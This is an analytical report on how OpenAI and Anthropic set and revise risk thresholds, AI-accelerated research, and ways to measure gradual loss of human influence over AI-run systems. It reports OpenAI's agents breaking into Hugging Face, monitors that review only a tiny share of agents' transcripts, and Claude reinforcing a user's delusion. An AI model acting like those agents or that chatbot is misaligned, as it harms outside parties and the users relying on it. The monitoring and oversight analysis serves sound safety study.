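OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement at two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the High level for cybersecurity depended on AI automating the work, although AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before then, and that the Critical level was extremely high. A model reached the Critical level less than a year and a half after OpenAI published the framework.

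Anthropic reassesses risk both on a schedule and in response to certain events. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These reviews would not catch changes that happen while a model stays at the same stage, such as customers handing it more and more decisions.

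None of Anthropic's four thresholds or OpenAI's three tracked categories covers a gradual loss of human influence. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI comes closest because it depends partly on how heavily people rely on AI systems. But it concerns sabotage, and AI systems that did what their owners asked could take over most decisions without crossing it. Anthropic limits the policy that sets its thresholds to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on social effects. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has headings for loss of control and harmful manipulation. Both could contribute to gradual disempowerment, but people outside a company could lose influence even if the company kept every model under its control.

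### OpenAI's Critical level and the pauses

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It then applied its strictest security rules to Astra without waiting for proof. By contrast, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was not ready on the evening before the Challenger launch.

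OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra had crossed the threshold. Given suitable tools, Astra could find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without step-by-step human direction. Crossing the threshold did not rule out a release, and OpenAI prepared one with stronger safeguards.

The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had at least as much effect. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored the jobs one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.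 OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra, so nobody can tell what effect the threshold would have had alone.

Before the break-in, OpenAI monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which models used tools. It now monitors all such training and testing for its more capable models. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI also conceded that it needed to go beyond its Preparedness Framework, which it was rewriting, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

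In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting the company's safety standards required more time.

### Anthropic's test for a twofold speed-up

Part of Anthropic's automated research threshold is in effect a rate limit. The company compares the pace of AI progress, v, with two reference rates. One is the fastest pace it observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly to the research. The other is the pace it would expect without that contribution. The test requires

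v ≥ 2 × the higher of the two rates

The threshold also requires that automated research plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubled rate of progress, and that the trend seem likely to produce even greater acceleration. A doubled rate means two years of normal progress in one year. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

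The observed past pace is a fixed baseline, so progress driven by AI cannot raise it, which avoids the main weakness of moving baselines. But a rate limit doesn't restrict total progress. Five years at 1.9 times the past pace would bring 9.5 years of progress without crossing the threshold. Crossing it would not necessarily oblige Anthropic to slow down, either, because its policy requires the company to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

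METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's progress for 11 weeks from August to October. It concluded in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The details in the table come from Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

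| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, possibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's own index of test scores | 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| Employees' informal estimates of their own productivity gain | about 12 |

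METR considered the employees' estimates very weak evidence. It was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI.

METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's earlier 1.7 because it includes newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace hadn't changed. An outsider might therefore miss the acceleration until the company released those models.

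Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This is open to doubt because the best single estimate of the speed-up is slightly below 2, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the proper baseline were 20 percent higher, a speed-up of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6. But an expected doubling also meets the threshold, and METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this.

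An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to reliably distinguish 1.9 from 2. The sensible response is to prepare as though the models had crossed the threshold, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic did something similar earlier, in February 2026. It judged that its Opus 4.6 model did not cross an older AI research threshold, but found this increasingly difficult to establish, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage (Anthropic, 2026).

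A company can also obscure a close result by reporting only which side of the limit it falls on. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of an Anthropic report from August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

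Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a company report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy. His argument for secrecy is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment about whether Anthropic has crossed a limit it set itself.

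### A waiting period and a proposal for shared limits

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would limit the speed of development by waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days but said even a short wait would stop a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

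If each generation helps to build the next, the wait sets a maximum number of generations a year:

365 ÷ 14 ≈ 26

A 60-day wait would allow about six cycles a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The 14-day rule therefore limits extremely fast cycles but would hardly slow a company that produced a new model every few months. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and might extend the delay. He said no incident had prompted the postponement. The company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

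The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Developers would pass successive thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of a text.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of the values, on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 to 40 to 47 percent. The measured value changed smoothly while important new abilities appeared. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,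 expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them.

A limit on perplexity could catch a danger that nobody had thought to test for, but developers would have to set it without knowing which abilities models would have beyond it. Like the existing thresholds, it would not measure how much influence people retain.

### Have Anthropic's limits moved?

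Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In the February rewrite, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the industry should do. The company reasoned that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones might take the lead, leaving the world less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

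The rewrite was the largest of several changes, and they did not all go in one direction.

| Date | Change | Effect on Anthropic's obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2024 | Regular evaluations due every six months instead of three | Looser |
| Mar. 2025 | New weapons threshold, and two AI research thresholds instead of one | More detailed |
| May 2025 | A security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
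| Feb. 2026 | No general promise to hold back without adequate safeguards, but regular risk reports and public safety goals | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
| Apr. 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's oversight bodies, can demand outside review | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Steady overall progress does not cross the research threshold, even if AI makes it much faster than it would otherwise be | Narrower |
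| July 2026 | Full risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Looser |

In 2024 Anthropic finished its evaluations three days late. It later doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter schedule had led to rushed tests. The change resembles Alaska Airlines' doubling of its greasing interval in 1988, except that Anthropic published its reason and Alaska's is unknown. Anthropic also dropped a sixfold safety margin from its tests because its methods could not reliably predict such a margin. Anthropic was honest about the limits of its methods, but uncertainty is usually a reason to keep a margin.

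The July clarification has a reasonable purpose, since Anthropic wants this threshold to detect runaway acceleration. But if progress without AI slowed to half its former pace and AI doubled it, overall progress would look normal and the threshold would not be triggered, even though half of the progress would depend on AI.

The critics of the February rewrite have a stronger case. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the new safety goals are explicitly not hard commitments. Anthropic did say it would delay development if it clearly led the field and couldn't show that catastrophic risk was contained, or if competitors had strong safeguards that it had yet to match. That is better than NASA's practice with the O-rings, because it names conditions under which the stricter rule returns. But Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions apply, and it concedes that it will often lack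 the information to know.

### Learning or normalization of deviance?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers are following the pattern Vaughan found at NASA. They compare AI development with the Challenger disaster, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They see the same four mechanisms in each:

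- Commercial and national competition makes safety work seem like an obstacle.
- Developers treat earlier releases without a catastrophe as evidence that the next will be safe.
- Warnings do not reach the people who decide.
- Developers write, test and enforce their own limits, much as Boeing employees did safety work on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

Some evidence for each mechanism appeared in 2026. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the February rewrite, and it redacted much of METR's evidence. But Barkett and colleagues, like Rasmussen, drew only on disasters, so their work can't show how often organizations with these problems avoid one. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, from healthcare to rail. If it is that common, finding it at an AI developer does little to help predict an accident.

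The paper acknowledges these limits, stating that "consistency is not proof". It also notes that AI developers are much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were, but expresses doubt that awareness is enough. Another difficulty is that normalization of deviance requires an existing norm. NASA's engineers originally expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings, whereas AI developers have few comparable standards, and current industry practice easily becomes the baseline.

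David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 major launches before resigning in October 2026. In an essay that Mowshowitz quotes at length, he writes that in three and a half years he never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping airplanes, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. He wants AI companies to have the redundancy and careful planning of nuclear plants and busy airports, and he thinks rules will not be enough without a change of culture.

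Robinson's account carries weight because he helped write the rules he now considers insufficient. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of his criticism correct. But Robinson says the need for such expertise is new because AI has become far more capable and dangerous within six months. This problem differs from falling standards, because a company's margin of safety can shrink as its models become more dangerous even if its safeguards stay the same.

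The replies to Robinson come closer to normalization of deviance. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, regretted promoting "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models in steps and learning from their use. He thought it had become an excuse to release products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon answered that the practice had been a massive success, since developers would also learn from it that further scaling was too dangerous. Both can be right. Developers learn from releasing a model only if they are willing to stop when the results are bad.

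OpenAI showed that willingness when it paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. NASA, by contrast, canceled no launches when an O-ring eroded past its predicted maximum. But most of OpenAI's steps followed a break-in or a sudden jump in ability, so they are weak evidence of how it would respond to a slow decline in safety. Anthropic's postponed training run is better evidence if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it. Neither company has shown that it would sustain a long delay while a competitor moved ahead.

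Barkett and colleagues propose distinguishing learning from the normalization of deviance by looking at what prompts a company to change its policies. Changes that respond to new safety information suggest learning, while changes that follow competitive events and make the rules more permissive suggest normalization. By this test, OpenAI's pauses look like learning and Anthropic's February rewrite looks like normalization. The test is imperfect because a company could be right that pausing unilaterally would make the world less safe. If OpenAI eventually releases GPT-6.1 Astra, it would still be informative to see whether it does so because the model's safety results have improved or because a competitor has released something similar.

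## Measuring slow changes in human influence over AI-run systems

AI developers' thresholds do not cover a gradual loss of human influence, so warning of it requires other measures. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organization RAND, note that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking such a loss. Researchers have begun to measure parts of it, such as which decisions people hand over to a chatbot and how well doctors work without AI assistance.

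### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues, used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. It defines people as situationally disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the study mainly rates the potential for disempowerment as none, mild, moderate, or severe.

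The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048 percent, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. In 0.018 percent, they had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. The last two figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets.

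Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of use. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people use Claude for. If programmers used it more, the rate would fall even if nothing improved for anyone else.

The ratings are also less precise than the reported agreement suggests. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. But a rater that called every conversation mild would also be within one level of the human's rating in all but the severe cases.

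Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so to look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in subjects can't fully explain the increase.

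The study can't rule out several other explanations for the increase. Users may have become more willing to disclose personal problems, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. New Claude models came out around the same time, but the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping at their release. Better models could also raise the rate by making fewer simple mistakes. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, including 500 complaints about simple mistakes and 50 disempowering conversations, or 5 percent of the total. If the complaints fall by half, the same 50 conversations make up 6.7 percent of the remaining 750.

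Customer satisfaction would be a poor substitute for these ratings. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with the potential to disempower them, and to those where they had adopted a false belief. Their approval fell below average when they had acted or judged against their own values, since they often expressed regret in those conversations.

### How much research Claude leads

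Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company used Slack messages and other internal records to rate the work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 percent of the work was at that level or above, and none was at AL5.

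Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. A new model might also rate the same task differently from its predecessor, which would look like a change in the work.

The index depends on where the line between AL3 and AL4 falls. At least 64 percent of the work was at AL3 in August, and a small increase in Claude's independence could move much of it to AL4 at once. Supervisors could also pay much less attention to work already at AL4 without changing the index.

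A rising share does not even prove that people do less. Suppose researchers carry out 100 tasks, and Claude then leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Its share is

35 ÷ 135 ≈ 26 percent

although the researchers still do everything they did before. The Indian Express reports that METR found human researchers still in control at Anthropic in October, with AI working mostly as an assistant.

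People see very little of the agents' work, judging by the company's monitoring figures. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August, and an automatic monitor blocked one in 47,000 of their decisions, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, so people saw about one in every one to two million. These were the highest-priority cases, so the figure is less alarming than it looks, but the share will shrink if the number of agents grows and the number of human reviewers doesn't.

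Anthropic has also tracked how its customers use Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that in February 2025, 43 percent of use was automation, where people hand over a task, and 57 percent was collaboration. A later Economic Index report from Anthropic gives about 50 percent automation on Claude.ai and 77 percent among businesses that connect Claude to their own software. The business figure was new in that report, so the difference between 43 and 77 percent reflects a change in coverage and is not evidence that behavior changed.

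### Doctors' detection rates without AI

Neither of Anthropic's series shows what people could still do without the AI. Colonoscopy studies provide better evidence because researchers can switch off the software that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen and compare the doctor's results.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way. In that study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers had performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of procedures in the three months before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4 percent in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence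 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was not randomized, so the patients examined without AI before its introduction may have differed from those examined without it afterward. Seasonal variation or another trend could also explain some of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill in Norway. They recorded how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after a period of using AI.

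| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. But this doesn't rule out a modest loss. A simple calculation for the experienced doctors gives a fall of 1.1 points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 4.9 to a rise of 2.7. The studies also tested somewhat different situations, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish centers had recently made it routine.

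Variation between doctors matters as much for monitoring as the averages do. Before using AI, one experienced Norwegian doctor found polyps in 11.6 percent of procedures and another in 37.3 percent, so each doctor needs a personal baseline. With 100 procedures and a true rate of 30 percent, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so a real fall of six points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

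People can lose some skills without losing influence. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which people can forget without harm if they have GPS. But doctors still need their unaided skill if they have to notice what the software misses.

### RAND's model of who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux use social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and whether they consist of people or AI systems.

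Take a committee of five people who decide by majority vote. Any three, four or five of them are decisive, which makes 16 coalitions, ten of them minimal. AI can reduce the members' influence in three ways:

- **Disenfranchisement** takes people out of the decision. If AI does the work of two members and their seats disappear, any two of the remaining three can decide.
- **AI enfranchisement** gives AI systems a vote. If they take two of the five seats, the three remaining people can decide by themselves only if they all agree. If AI takes a third seat, people can no longer decide without it.
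- **Agenda control** leaves the votes alone but lets AI choose the options. Five people may vote freely on a shortlist that omits the proposal all of them would have preferred.

| Committee | Minimal decisive coalitions | Of these, all human | Can AI outvote the people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10, with 3 members each | 10 | no |
| 3 people | 3, with 2 members each | 3 | no |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 10, with 3 members each | 1 | no |
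| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 10, with 3 members each | 0 | yes |
| 5 people, shortlist by AI | 10, with 3 members each | 10 | no, but it limits their choice |

If one counts only votes, the last row looks the same as the first. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three and "practically invisible", because people would never learn which options the AI had excluded.

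In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A committee of five people who must all agree also fits this description, so a monitor has to check who belongs to the coalition. The mathematics alone can't establish that the end state is irreversible. A city council that gave its planning committee's votes to AI could take them back if it still had the authority and expertise to do so. Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing for this ability.

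They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. Such a minimum is a level threshold, so it has the usual weakness against slow change. If every five-member committee had to include three people, AI systems could still take two seats on each of 1,000 committees, or 2,000 of the 5,000 seats, without breaking the rule. A cumulative budget across all committees could limit this, and tracking the composition of coalitions over time, as Moon and Boudreaux propose, would at least reveal it, but neither would detect a biased shortlist.

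### Better AI or less scrutiny?

AI adoption figures do not separate uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. If a programmer lets AI write all her code, AI's share of the code is 100 percent. That figure doesn't show whether she is building things she could never have built alone, approving code she doesn't understand, or both.

Less frequent approval can be an ambiguous sign of declining human influence. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest unattended runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, nearly doubled within three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Experienced users let it act without approval more often but also interrupted it more, so they may have changed how they supervised it rather than supervising it less.

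Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how widely the AI's authority extends. A change in the override rate needs particular care. If reviewers override only real errors,

override rate = AI's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 10 percent of cases and reviewers catch 80 percent of them, so they override 8 percent of its recommendations. A year later they override only 4 percent. The table gives two possible reasons.

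| | AI's error rate | Errors caught | Override rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% of cases |
| The AI improved | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% of cases |
| Reviewers stopped looking closely | 10% | 40% | 4% | 6% of cases |

The second explanation deserves serious attention wherever people are slowing the work down. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company in that position can speed up by improving its review process or by cutting back on review.

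Planted errors can distinguish the two. Someone inserts known errors among the AI's recommendations, records how many the reviewers catch, and removes the rest before they do harm. In the example, reviewers would still catch 160 of 200 planted errors if the AI had improved, but only 80 if they had stopped looking closely.

The number of planted errors determines how soon a slow decline becomes visible. Suppose the share caught falls from 80 percent by one point a month. With 200 planted errors a month, the monthly result has a standard deviation of

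√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) ≈ 2.8 points

so the decline is about 0.35 standard deviations a month. The delay formula for CUSUM, with the usual settings of k = 0.5 and h = 5, then gives

0.5 ÷ 0.35 + √(10 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 7 months

With only 20 planted errors a month, the delay is about 14 months. By the time the alarm goes off, reviewers would be catching 73 percent of the errors in the first case and 66 percent in the second.

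These settings are stricter than necessary for a single office. At these settings, a chart that detects only declines would give a false alarm about once in 78 years of monthly readings. With h = 3, it would give one about every ten years, and the delay with 20 planted errors would fall from 14 months to 12. Planting more errors shortens the delay more than adjusting the chart does.

Planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them has limits. People can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and reviewers may learn to recognize the planted ones. If the AI's real mistakes become subtler while the planted ones stay the same, reviewers will do better on the test than on real mistakes. Making the planted errors harder to spot would lower scores even if reviewers were just as careful. An organization could keep one set of planted errors at constant difficulty to measure change,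 and regularly update another to test whether reviewers can handle current mistakes. It could also test for agenda control by removing a good option from a shortlist and seeing whether anyone asks for it.

### A monitoring program

A public office that uses AI to recommend decisions on benefit claims could combine these measures. It would first fix their definitions, such as whether a reviewer overrides the AI by correcting a date or only by reversing its decision. When the office replaces the AI that rates its records, it should have the old and new versions rate the same month's records. If the old version rates 26 percent of the work as led by AI and the new one rates 30 percent, four percentage points of the increase measured after the switch come from the change of version.

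The office also needs a fixed baseline, preferably from before it relied heavily on AI. One month's planted errors are too few to set this baseline, but about 800 would reduce its uncertainty to half the normal monthly variation. If the work changes so much that the office needs a new baseline, it should keep reporting results against the old one as well.

Someone independent should keep the original data and definitions, as Anthropic's experience shows. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that in February 2026 the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily automate entry-level researchers' jobs. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought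 those models could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

A keeper must also be able to publish its findings. If a company may redact them, the keeper should at least have the right to disclose, as METR did at Anthropic, that there were redactions and whether important findings depended on the redacted material.

Before it has any results, the office should agree on what it will do about them. It might adopt rules like these:

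| Result | Agreed response |
|---|---|
| The planted-error chart gives an alarm | Reviewers get fewer cases each, and the AI gets no new authority until they recover |
| Time per decision has halved since the baseline | A second team rechecks a random sample of decisions |
| Staff can't handle urgent claims without AI | The office hires or retrains people before delegating more |
| Nobody has supplied results for two months | The office treats the test as failed |

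The third result requires a takeover drill, in which staff work without AI. Suppose the office receives 1,000 claims a day, 150 of them urgent, and has ten employees who can each decide 20 a day by hand. Together they can decide 200, enough to cover the urgent claims during an outage. If lack of practice slows them to 14 each, they can decide only 140, but nobody would notice the shortfall while the AI is running.

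As well as speed, a drill should test whether staff have access to the original records, someone with the authority to decide, and enough knowledge to explain their decisions. Like dam reviews, drills have to happen often enough to leave time to fix problems, in this case by retraining staff.

Practice without AI can harm patients. Inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found polyps in about eight more patients per 100 when they used AI. If the software caused the whole difference, doctors made to work unaided would miss those polyps. Hospitals could use recorded examinations for some of the practice, although these don't test how well a doctor handles the instrument.

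### Who could run it

No single organization could monitor every area. National statistics offices could track labor's share of income and how people spend their working time. Regulators could require planted-error tests and drills in hospitals or banks, and public auditors could do the same for government offices. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could include the makeup of decisive coalitions among its measures of AI risk.

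Outside evaluators are the obvious candidates to measure these changes inside AI companies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to its employees'. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies and third parties track how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert instructions or controls. Epoch AI has argued for a shared list of AI research tasks, modeled on O*NET, the US database of occupations. This would make companies easier to compare if they used the list consistently.

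People outside these institutions can collect published figures, as the website *Tracking AI Influence* sets out to do for the economy, culture and social life. But they can't repair a data series whose definition has changed, or recover conversations that a company has deleted.

Much of the necessary information is still missing. Anthropic's index covers one company and six months, and the conversation study covers one chatbot and provides little evidence about institutions. Neither shows how well an organization could work without AI. Anthropic could add this to its index by measuring how quickly its researchers could take over a sample of the work that Claude now leads.
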